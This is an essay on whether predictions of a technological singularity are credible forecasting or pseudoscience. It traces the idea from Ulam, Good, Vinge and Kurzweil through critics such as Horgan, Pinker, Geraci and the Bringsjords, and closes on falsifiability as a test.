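# Predictions of a technological singularity: credible forecasting or pseudoscience

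## What is predicted when people predict a singularity

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence pushes technical change beyond what people can understand or control. Mathematicians, science-fiction writers and inventors have discussed the idea since the mid-twentieth century, and in 2026 some heads of AI companies claimed that the period had begun. Critics reply that such forecasts are religion or escapism in technical language. The two sides disagree partly because the word has several meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine from the literature and reports that many writers mix them.

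The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. Hardly anyone who predicts a technological singularity expects anything to become infinite, but Sandberg complained that the metaphor had led people to dismiss the idea as physically impossible.

Most versions of the prediction involve superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) gives a rough standard: a superintelligent system is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This assumes a single scale of intelligence for people, mice and machines, which Chalmers concedes someone might deny.

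The usual proposed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement. People build an AI system that is good at designing AI systems. It designs a successor that is also a better designer, and so can produce something better still. In Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, the loop runs through improving AI software, improving chip technology, and producing chips. AI would probably take over the software work first, and the delays there are the shortest because a new round requires only training a new model. Chip production has the longest delays because it requires building factories. Theorists disagree about whether successive rounds would speed up or fade.

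### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" enters this history in an obituary, Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam mentioned a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the acceleration of technology and of changes in how people live. He wrote that this trend gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. The remark is one sentence long and includes no date, mechanism or intelligent machines. Later writers often treat it as von Neumann's own forecast, but it is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation and does not make clear which speaker chose the word.

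The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. The widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

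The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers and Sandberg both end the quotation before this condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

Good's article attracted little notice at the time, according to Chalmers. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge first called this kind of event a "singularity" in a 1983 opinion piece, and gave it a much wider audience ten years later with a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

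Vinge argues for a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate possible outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Entities that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from other animals. Vinge treated greater speed alone as the weaker form of the idea. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and concluded that the best guesses about the future should start from minds that are qualitatively better than ours.

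Vinge reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations now led to something unknowable in the near future. He also saw that his idea of the singularity differed somewhat from the one Ulam had described. Von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

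The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, a definition reproduced in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. Kurzweil attributes this change to what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In Sandberg's summary, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. As a process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, which raises the rate again. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and then a new method replaces it and growth continues. Kurzweil also applies the law to biological evolution and treats technological evolution as a continuation of it.

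In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeated his earlier book's predictions that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that people will merge with their machines by 2045. He calls this merger the Singularity, whereas Vinge's essay uses the word for a point beyond which the future can't be predicted.

### Three versions that do not fit together

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007), who belongs to Good's camp, sorted the discussion into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The claims are as follows, in slightly plainer words.

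| Version | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Minds smarter than ours could build smarter minds still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away: each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence arrives before physical limits intervene |
| Limit to prediction (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, well beyond new gadgets | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
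| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates the change to come | Change follows smooth curves, so one can say with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |

The core claims support each other. A person can believe that technology accelerates, that the acceleration will produce smarter minds, and that those minds will make the world strange.

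The strong versions of these claims contradict each other. Extending the historical curve of computing power to 2099 means projecting it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If Vinge's strong claim is true, nobody can make that projection, because it requires guessing what minds better than one's own will do. If the strong form of Good's claim is true, the projection is wrong, because designers who think at the speed of transistors will not keep to the pace of human engineers. Kurzweil's own dates have the same problem. He predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the merger in 2045, and if machines pass the human level soon after reaching it, most of the sixteen years between those dates fall in the period that Vinge says nobody can predict.

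How badly Vinge's claim that the future after the singularity is unpredictable conflicts with Kurzweil's dated curve depends on how literally one takes Vinge. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the claim with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level. But a weak player who cannot predict its moves can still safely predict that it will win, so it seems possible to predict some effects of a stronger mind without predicting its methods. Vinge himself discussed what immortality might do to a mind after the singularity. A defender of Kurzweil could add that people who merge with the machines will not be trying to predict them from the outside. These replies leave room for rough expectations about life after the singularity, but they give much less support to a curve with dates on it.

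Evidence for one version need not be evidence for another. A century of steadily falling computing costs would support Kurzweil's extrapolation up to the point where machines outthink people. It has little bearing on whether Good's loop would run away, and if Vinge is right, it is no guide to what happens once machines outthink people.

### Three elements and two routes

Eden (2016) attempted a common definition in *The Singularity Controversy*, after years of conference sessions and a volume of essays in which critics and advocates debated. Eden concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence means minds so capable that IQ scores no longer measure anything useful about them. Acceleration means that some quantity, such as computations per dollar, economic output or intelligence itself,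 grows ever faster, though authors disagree about which. Discontinuity means a turning point in human history, which may take hours or decades and after which earlier experience is a poor guide.

Historical uses of the term do not all fit this definition. Ulam's sentence does not mention superintelligence. Kurzweil's smooth curves are hard to reconcile with a discontinuity, even one that takes decades. One of the meanings Sandberg lists is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which does not require superhuman minds.

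Eden's three elements are still useful as a checklist for identifying what a critic denies. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects something beyond present-day minds to emerge, and rejects only the discontinuity. In Chaisson's view, the next step need be no more important on a cosmic scale than the earlier emergence of other complex systems. Someone with this view agrees with much of what singularity forecasters say but does not predict a singularity.

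Eden also distinguishes a singularity in which the superintelligence is a machine from one in which it is us, or our descendants, with minds enhanced by technology. Vinge had already called the second approach intelligence amplification, and described four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought amplification was very likely easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Kurzweil's merger fits the second scenario, although it also needs advanced AI.

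According to Eden, the machine scenario is often dystopian and the enhancement scenario usually utopian. Vinge's view gives reason to doubt that pairing. He had hoped that enhancing humans would turn out to be clearly safer, but he ended up unconvinced. He saw that enhancing individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might lack. The distinction between the scenarios also matters for the evidence, because measurements of what AI systems can do bear directly on a machine singularity but only indirectly on whether anyone will merge with such a system.

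### Four claims in one prediction

Whichever version they prefer, people who predict a singularity usually assert several things at once, and the arguments for them are quite different.

The most basic claim is that machines better than people at designing machines could rapidly lead to superintelligence. Good argued for this claim. It concerns what would follow if such machines existed, so one can examine it without taking a view on when they will exist.

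Predicting a date for the singularity is much bolder than proposing a mechanism for it. Good gave the twentieth century, Vinge gave 2005 to 2030, and Kurzweil gave 2029 and 2045. Such dates need separate support, which often comes from trends in computer hardware. Chalmers takes the mechanism seriously but distrusts that support because he thinks the main bottleneck is software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its probability before 2100 at somewhere over one half. The twentieth century ended without the machine Good predicted, which refutes his date but leaves the reasoning about machine design largely unaffected.

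Vinge also held that a singularity is inevitable if it is possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first, even if every government in the world fears the result. He allowed that a singularity might never happen, in which case he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. Chalmers is more guarded, concluding that a singularity will happen only in the absence of what he calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the research. On his view, a singularity could be possible and still not occur because people chose to stop it.

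The last claim is that a singularity will bring salvation or doom. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and by 1965 he was saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge listed physical extinction among the possible outcomes and immortality among the best. Chalmers mentions both a cure for all known diseases and the end of humanity. Kurzweil is the clear optimist of the group. These outcomes don't follow from the mechanism alone, but require further premises about what the new minds would want and who would control them.

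A critic can reject any of these claims and accept others. Someone who finds the talk of immortality religious is objecting to the promise of salvation, and perhaps to the motives of those who make it, but has not yet addressed Good's argument. Likewise, a defender who shows that recursive self-improvement is coherent has not justified the predicted date of 2045.

In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report on the singularity that brought the dispute to working engineers. The report's sharpest critics called the predictions religious, escapist and pseudoscientific, and said that engineers should work on practical problems instead.

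## The charge of escapism and pseudoscience, and the replies

The sharpest attack in the special report came from John Horgan, a science writer whose earlier book *The Undiscovered Mind* describes how the mind resists explanation. In *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), he criticized the prediction that biological and nonbiological intelligence would soon merge. The growth of computing power made singularity enthusiasts confident, but brain specialists found the prediction naive.

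Horgan's argument starts from the neural code, the rules by which the electrical pulses of brain cells represent perceptions, memories and thoughts. Neuroscientists had not found these rules in 2008. According to Messerly's (2016) summary in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, Horgan considered this the most profound problem in science and by far the hardest. Cracking the code might make possible mind-reading, bionic enhancement and even uploading (transferring a person's mind to a computer). But a general theory might not be enough for uploading. Horgan cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that each brain is unique and keeps changing in response to experience. Engineers would therefore also have to decode the individual brain of the person being uploaded.

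Horgan then attributed belief in the singularity to a "yearning for transcendence". He argued that believers want to escape death, and that technology now offers what religion used to offer. He concluded that the singularity is a religious vision rather than a scientific one, "a kind of rapture for nerds". (In popular evangelical Christianity, the Rapture is when God lifts believers from the earth into heaven.) He called it one of many "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies" and wanted engineers to work on the world's problems instead.

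Horgan's claim about the neural code is an objection to the evidence, and later discoveries can strengthen or weaken it. He needs his claim about yearning, which is a psychological explanation of why people believe in the singularity, only if the belief is badly supported, because a well-supported belief requires no special explanation. His argument therefore depends mostly on the neuroscience.

### The other critics of 2008

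Glenn Zorpette, IEEE Spectrum's executive editor, introduced the magazine's report with an editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He mainly attacked Kurzweil's conclusion that some people alive today will live indefinitely. Zorpette wrote that a mere journalist could question this "because we all know it's wrong". That isn't an argument, but he went on to give some. He complained of extrapolations that readers had to take on trust, and of a flawed grasp of neuroscience and physiology. Most of all, he objected to the schedule. He argued that a conscious computer 400 years from now wouldn't help someone obsessed with their own mortality, so the predicted date has to fall within about 25 years.

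Zorpette conceded a good deal in the editorial. He described the brain as a powerful and odd computer, and reported that most mathematical philosophers think a machine could re-create all its functions, including consciousness. "It's a matter of time," he wrote. He also acknowledged that some versions of the singularity do not promise everlasting life. By his account, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who all wrote for the report, were confident that consciousness would arise in a machine. They were much more doubtful about uploading, especially in time for anyone then living. So several critics accepted that machine minds are possible, but disputed the dates and the promise of rescue from death. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, another contributor, objected to the extrapolation from exponential growth.

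The magazine also collected short opinions from well-known scientists and engineers. The psychologist Steven Pinker said there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely or even possible, and he listed futures imagined in his childhood that never arrived, such as domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars. He added that processing power alone does not magically solve problems.

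Pinker objects that the forecasters have no evidence, only a vivid picture of the future. His objection doesn't depend on anyone's longing for immortality. His list shows that vividness is a poor guide, but because it contains only failed forecasts, nobody can use it to work out how often technological forecasts fail.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different kind of doubt in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, written just after he read Kurzweil's 2005 book. He granted that humans might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains a century from now, but he thought this less likely than enthusiasts commonly supposed, and no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease. He shared much of Horgan's practical concern but did not call the idea a fantasy.

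### How close is the resemblance to religion?

Horgan and Zorpette made the comparison with religion in passing. Scholars of religion have worked it out in detail, and the most developed version is Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Robert Geraci studied popular-science books, chiefly two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil, and set them beside ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation and 4 Ezra. He calls the outlook of the modern books "Apocalyptic AI". The parallels he draws are these:

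| | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will end it | God, soon and by a fixed plan | Technological evolution, soon and inevitably |
| The new world | A kingdom free of all evil | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds |
| The new body | A glorified, angelic body | A robot body, and later only software |
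| The dead | God resurrects them | Computers simulate them as near-perfect replicas |

The parallels with religion are close, and writers who predict a singularity sometimes draw them openly. Geraci notes that Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and refers to the need for a new religion. Geraci credits these writers with intellectual honesty about the parallels and thinks their commentators have missed it.

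Geraci goes further and says that the modern beliefs result from the older ones, which pervade Western culture. He supports this mainly by contrasting the West with Japan. He argues that Shinto and Buddhist ideas there let people treat robots as able to take part in sacred life, and that Shinto priests performed rituals when early industrial robots arrived in factories. Japanese writers on robots noticed the religious connection but did not promise their readers an escape from the body.

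The contrast is suggestive, but it compares only two cultures, which differ in many other ways. People who hope to escape death may also invent similar stories independently, because any such story needs a flawed present body and something better to replace it. Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are plausible. He studies how they shape public attitudes and the funding of robotics, which they can do whether or not they come true.

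Geraci's choice of texts limits what he can show. Popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil are the right place to look for promises of eternal life, but the argument in Good's 1965 article has no obvious counterpart in the Book of Revelation. Geraci also reports disagreement among the writers he studies. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

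In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner made a narrower comparison, with popular American evangelical writing and in particular with Hal Lindsey. Lindsey described the events of the end times in detail and claimed that they would occur within a generation. Kurzweil also gives details and a date not far off. This adds a religious example to Zorpette's point about convenient schedules.

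Singler, an anthropologist, discusses groups that try to perfect human rationality and deride religion, yet return to religious stories and images. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a history of ideas published in 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the wish to build a machine with general intelligence grew out of seven overlapping movements, which the acronym covers. These include transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, and Gebru and Torres trace their values to twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence concerns where the goal came from and whom it serves. They treat the machine's feasibility separately, arguing that nobody can test an undefined system for safety in the way engineers test one with a specific use.

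Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, combined both kinds of criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Horgan (2025) writes in *The Singularity Cult* that Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonization are feasible and desirable, and what the people who promise them want. Becker also traces these ideas to a particular kind of science fiction. *Vico's Singularity*, a review in Programmable Mutter, describes him as clearly right about that influence. It is hard to dispute, since Vinge wrote such fiction as well as forecasting the singularity.

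### Are believers relying on faith alone?

All these studies describe where the belief comes from or what it looks like. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, asked instead whether anyone has grounds for it. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) outlines their argument, and a longer version with a third author appeared in the volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.

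The Bringsjords classify the claim that a singularity will come within about a century as "weighty-and-unseen", meaning that it entails some profound event or being that nobody can yet observe. A person can hold such a belief on one of three bases. A rationalist requires a deductive proof or argument, an empiricist requires direct perception of the thing itself, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. The Bringsjords say the abstract arguments for a singularity fail. They also say the observable facts count against one, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that attempts to converse in natural language. That leaves fideism, which they consider unacceptable in science and engineering.

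The three options leave out most of the reasoning that people use about the future. An agronomist who forecasts next year's harvest from rainfall and past yields doesn't perceive it, deduce it from axioms or take it on faith. The Bringsjords' scheme has milder versions of each position, and a moderate rationalist needs only an "evident" argument. Even so, the longer chapter attacks Chalmers's premise that human-level AI will eventually exist by describing a consistent mathematical situation in which the premise is false. That shows the premise is uncertain, which Chalmers never denied. A forecaster needs a premise to be probable, and the chapter gives little help in judging whether this one is.

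Vinge similarly replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that science depends on combining reason with observation and experiment. This combination is rarely available for questions about future technology, so planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is happening. He didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, because he thought that without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but also miss some wonderful innovations.

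The comparison with a toddler has not held up well. *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that by 2025 ChatGPT's text was so conversational that some people were falling in love. The Bringsjords had treated machines' conversational failures as direct evidence against a singularity, so by the same standard the later success must count at least somewhat in favour of one, though it doesn't prove that one is coming. It also shows that observation bears on the belief, which makes the label "fideism" harder to apply to anyone who pays attention to the evidence.

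### What a motive can prove

Messerly's main reply to Horgan is that wanting something to be true doesn't make it false. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the error of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. If Kurzweil believes in uploading because he is afraid to die, his fear isn't evidence about whether a computer can run a mind.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, a critic who also wrote for *Singularity Hypotheses*, compared the promise of digital immortality with religious teaching about the afterlife. She drew on terror management theory, according to which people hold on to certain beliefs because these ease their fear of death. She agreed, however, that none of this falsifies the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies religion. *AI's New Promise*, which she published with her colleague Jack Copeland in 2012, placed the hope of a post-human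 future in a long line of big promises about AI, going back to Alan Turing's in the late 1940s.

Messerly's second reply is weaker. He says Horgan discredits technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. In Messerly's view, religious immortality rests only on yearning, while technological immortality rests on "scientific possibilities". Horgan himself had allowed that cracking the neural code might make uploading possible. Messerly concludes that the singularity is science fiction for now, but not pseudoscience. However, many scientifically possible things will never happen. Horgan could accept the possibility and still say that the predicted dates are unsupported, and Messerly offers no evidence for them.

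Horgan put his charge to Yudkowsky directly in the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He introduced it by saying that he was astonished when smart people believed preposterous things, and his other example was a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts about the world by psychoanalysing people, when the question that mattered was what would happen once an AI could do the work that humans do in making AI smarter.

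In his 2005 book, Kurzweil had denied looking for an alternative to ordinary religious faith and said that he began studying technology trends for a practical reason, to time his inventions. This is believable as biography, and one can check an inventor's timing against the market. But it explains only how he came to draw the curves, not why he extended them as far as immortality. Geraci found the talk of a new religion in the same book.

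Chalmers responded to the complaint that the topic wastes people's time. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which still leaves thousands to think about the Internet and millions to think about the environment. This is a reason to study the possibility rather than to believe in it, and Chalmers didn't claim otherwise.

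It is a genetic fallacy to treat a claim's origins as refuting it, but motives matter when a reader has to take something on trust. Anyone can check Good's argument about machine design step by step, so the hopes of the person who presents it make no difference. But Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his judgements about which curves to extend, what computing power to treat as equal to a brain's, and how soon the software would follow. A reader who can't repeat these judgements has to rely on his, so it is reasonable to ask what answer he would like.

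In an interview with Kurzweil hosted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the novelist Cory Doctorow mentions Kurzweil's book *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which describes technologies that are supposed to keep baby boomers alive until technological immortality arrives. Doctorow was friendly to Kurzweil but couldn't tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief. Kurzweil was 77 in October 2025 and would be about 97 in 2045, his predicted date for the singularity. This is good evidence of a strong personal interest in the date and a reason to want independent support for it, but it isn't evidence that the date is wrong.

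The charge of escapism also doesn't fit everyone who predicts a singularity. Good and Vinge both allowed for human extinction, which a person looking for comfort would be unlikely to invent. A critic could reply that apocalyptic religion also predicts terrible events, and that fear can bias a forecaster as easily as hope can. But then the comparison with religion covers every prediction of a very good or very bad future, including the ones that come true, so it no longer distinguishes the unreliable ones.

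James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, raised another possible source of bias in predictions of superintelligence. His essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are "those building the very systems they warn against". Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grap for Power?* quotes the passage. In his view the prediction has become quasi-political, and people who accept it as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build such a machine. For the company heads who made singularity claims in 2026, commercial interest is a more plausible source of bias than fear of death, because exciting predictions attract investors. But like Horgan's diagnosis, this is a reason to check their claims and can't replace checking them.

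Michael Anissimov, a defender of the singularity, suspected that two of its critics, the Bringsjords, were influenced by human exceptionalism, the intuition that people have something special that no machine could duplicate. Horgan makes the same sort of argument against believers in the singularity, and neither argument proves much.

### AI without the neural code

Horgan's argument depends on neuroscience, and he was right that the neural code was unsolved. In general it still is. But since 2020 AI systems have learned to write, program and solve scientific problems, and their designers did not need to know how a brain does these things.

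Artificial neural networks are based on a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that, as an account of the brain, the model is "complete rubbish". Real neurons vary enormously, and they signal by how often they fire as well as whether they fire. A modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of nodes to match the complexity of a single biological neuron.

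The networks improved anyway, largely for reasons that had little to do with biology. In the 1980s researchers adopted backpropagation, a method for working out which connections in a network to adjust when it makes an error. It did not come directly from neuroscience. In the 2010s they learned to run many calculations at once on small chips, which let them build networks of dozens and then hundreds of layers. Neuroscience also contributed in places. For example, networks that recognize images use a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual system of cats. This finding was a useful hint about architecture, but it fell far short of revealing the code for thought.

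Similarly, the engineers who built large language models had no finished theory of language, and their systems learned to use it from examples. When the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Pinker in September 2025, they discussed how these models implicitly use linguistic insights while ignoring linguistic theory, according to the summary in *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (Cowen, 2025).

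So Horgan's premise does not support his conclusion about machine intelligence. It was a fair objection to Kurzweil's 2005 expectation that much of the software for human-level AI would come from reverse-engineering the brain, but engineers took a different route. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris described AI research to Quanta as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

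A defender of Horgan could say that the new route will stop short of human-level intelligence. Cobb holds that today's networks "do not understand anything", and that even a maggot knows the world in a way no computer does. Srikanth Ramaswamy, another of the neuroscientists Quanta interviewed, says the networks cannot reason as a brain does, and hopes that adding biological detail would help. If some ability does depend on how brains work, then not knowing the neural code would again be an obstacle. This is possible, but it is now a claim about particular abilities, which can be tested by seeing whether machines acquire them. In 2008 Horgan could cite ignorance about the brain as a general reason for doubt, but he no longer can, because the same ignorance did not prevent people from building ChatGPT.

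Neuroscientists now also learn from AI research. Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist best known for decoding how macaque monkeys perceive faces, built on research into how AI models represent faces. Her team could predict which neurons would fire when a monkey saw a given face, and could reconstruct the face from the pattern of firing. A post by UCLA_PLACEHOLDER quotes her as saying that advances in machine learning have taught us more about the essence of intelligence than anything neuroscience discovered in the past hundred years. That is one scientist's opinion, but the face experiments show that researchers have decoded a small part of the neural code.

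Horgan's argument is still strong against uploading, because an upload has to reproduce a particular brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators also spread across whole regions and change how the neurons there behave, and artificial networks have no obvious place for them. Even one neuron in a maggot, which only signals that the body has stretched too far, has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. Reading a face from a monkey's visual neurons is impressive but very far from copying a person's memories.

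Kurzweil's merger might not require a full upload. *We Are the Borg*, The American Scholar's review of his 2024 book, reports his point that neural implants already exist and can partly replace structures such as the hippocampus, which is vital for memory. Replacing part of one structure makes gradual enhancement more credible than sudden copying, but it doesn't show that anyone can transfer a mind. A defender might add that superintelligent machines would solve the neural code for us. If they did, uploading would depend on the singularity having already happened, so its predicted date could be no more certain than the date predicted for the machines.

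Proudfoot raised a problem for anyone who hopes to survive as software, and better neuroscience would not solve it. If a computer backup made while you are alive is merely a copy of you, it is still merely a copy when you die and it is the only thing left. The progress of AI since 2020 hasn't solved this problem either. Survival as software, the part of the prediction that most resembles religion, therefore also has the least evidence.

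### What the critics of 2008 say now

When *IEEE Spectrum* collected opinions on the singularity in 2008, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, thought that one might happen someday. He doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries, because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its proponents seemed to believe. In a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought that machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but had considered this too distant to worry about. Now he feared that AI would soon surpass humans and become as incomprehensible to them as humans are to cockroaches.

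Hofstadter's case does not fit the theory that people believe in a singularity because they want it to happen. He found the prospect traumatic, and he came to take it seriously because of what he saw machines do. Still, one person's change of mind is weak evidence about the future, and Hofstadter is no better placed than other experts to predict when superintelligence will arrive.

In October 2025, Horgan quoted his 2008 sentence about escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies and wrote, "I stand by that statement." He recalled that when he spoke as the "token skeptic" at the 2008 Singularity Summit, the proponents' own conference, he regarded the singularity as a harmless joke. He admitted that ChatGPT surprised him, and he now takes the singularity seriously, but as a political danger, because some of the richest men in the world believe in a version of it and have influence with the US government.

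Horgan supports his argument by noting that the mind-body problem remains unsolved and claiming that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness. The claim about cancer is too strong. US regulators approved the first checkpoint inhibitor in 2011, and these drugs have given long remissions to some patients with advanced melanoma. The rest of his list counts against Kurzweil's promise that science will conquer death, but not much against the prediction that machines will outthink people, where Horgan's own surprise is relevant. He describes ChatGPT as "automated-plagiarism algorithms" attached to vast databases, which dismisses how the system works but leaves open what its successors will be able to do.

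Pinker's later objections are more specific than his 2008 statement. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), he accepted that the brain's cognitive feats have a physical explanation, and he has never based his objections on the brain being mysterious. After ChatGPT appeared, he debated the physicist David Deutsch in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, published by the podcaster Joseph Walker. There Pinker argued that intelligence is a mechanism, or a set of them, that solves some problems in some environments, not a magic substance that an engineer can purify and pour into a computer in larger amounts. He therefore doubted that "artificial general intelligence" is a coherent goal, and saw no reason to expect one system to do everything when specialized ones are so much more efficient.

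Deutsch disagreed, arguing that a universal computer can run any program that any physical object can run, so some program must exist that does what a human mind does. He saw no sign that anyone was close to writing it. But both men found runaway improvement implausible because some steps take time however fast a machine thinks. A machine trying to cure a disease has to wait for clinical trials, and one trying to build better hardware has to do experiments. This is an objection to Good's mechanism itself, and its strength doesn't depend on whether anyone hopes to live forever.

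## What would make such a forecast scientific

Horgan called predictions of a singularity pseudoscientific. A pseudoscience is a doctrine that people present as scientific knowledge although it fails the standards of science. He was therefore accusing believers of more than being wrong, since scientists are often wrong and careful forecasters can be too. To judge the charge, a reader has to know those standards, and philosophers don't agree on them.

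The demarcation problem in philosophy is how to distinguish science from pseudoscience. Sven Ove Hansson's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008, revised 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the main attempts to solve it. It reports almost complete disagreement about the general criteria but near unanimity about particular cases, such as astrology, homeopathy and creationism. The singularity is not on Hansson's list of agreed cases, so a critic can't appeal to consensus and has to apply a criterion.

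### An observation that would count against it

Popper (1963) argued in *Science as Falsification* that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could conflict with it. By this standard, a theory that fits whatever happens isn't scientific, however often events seem to confirm it.

No observation could conflict with the claim that technology will transform everything sooner or later. If the world of 2100 looks much like the present one, defenders can say that the change is still coming or, because "transform" has no agreed meaning here, that it has already happened.

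Vinge's remark that he would be surprised by an arrival before 2005 or after 2030 can be tested. A superhuman intelligence in 2001 would have counted against it, and so would reaching 2031 without one. Vinge chose fixed dates deliberately. He had just written that the event would occur within thirty years, and then recalled Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated every year, with the deadline moving each time.

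The same essay contains an untestable claim: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Refuting it would require showing that a singularity is possible but will never happen, and no amount of waiting can show that. It therefore makes more sense to assess each of Vinge's claims separately than to call his whole forecast falsifiable or unfalsifiable.

Popper's standard is also low. In its strict form it concerns only the logic of a statement, so a prediction about the year 3000 passes although nobody alive can check it. Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, complained that it accepts as scientific any crank whose claims are plainly false. *Sciences and Pseudosciences* quotes his list of such people, which includes astrologers, water diviners and "the-world-is-about-to-enders". A prediction that the world will end next Tuesday is falsifiable. Giving a date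 can't be enough to make a singularity forecast scientific, since Cole-Turner compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey partly because both gave one.

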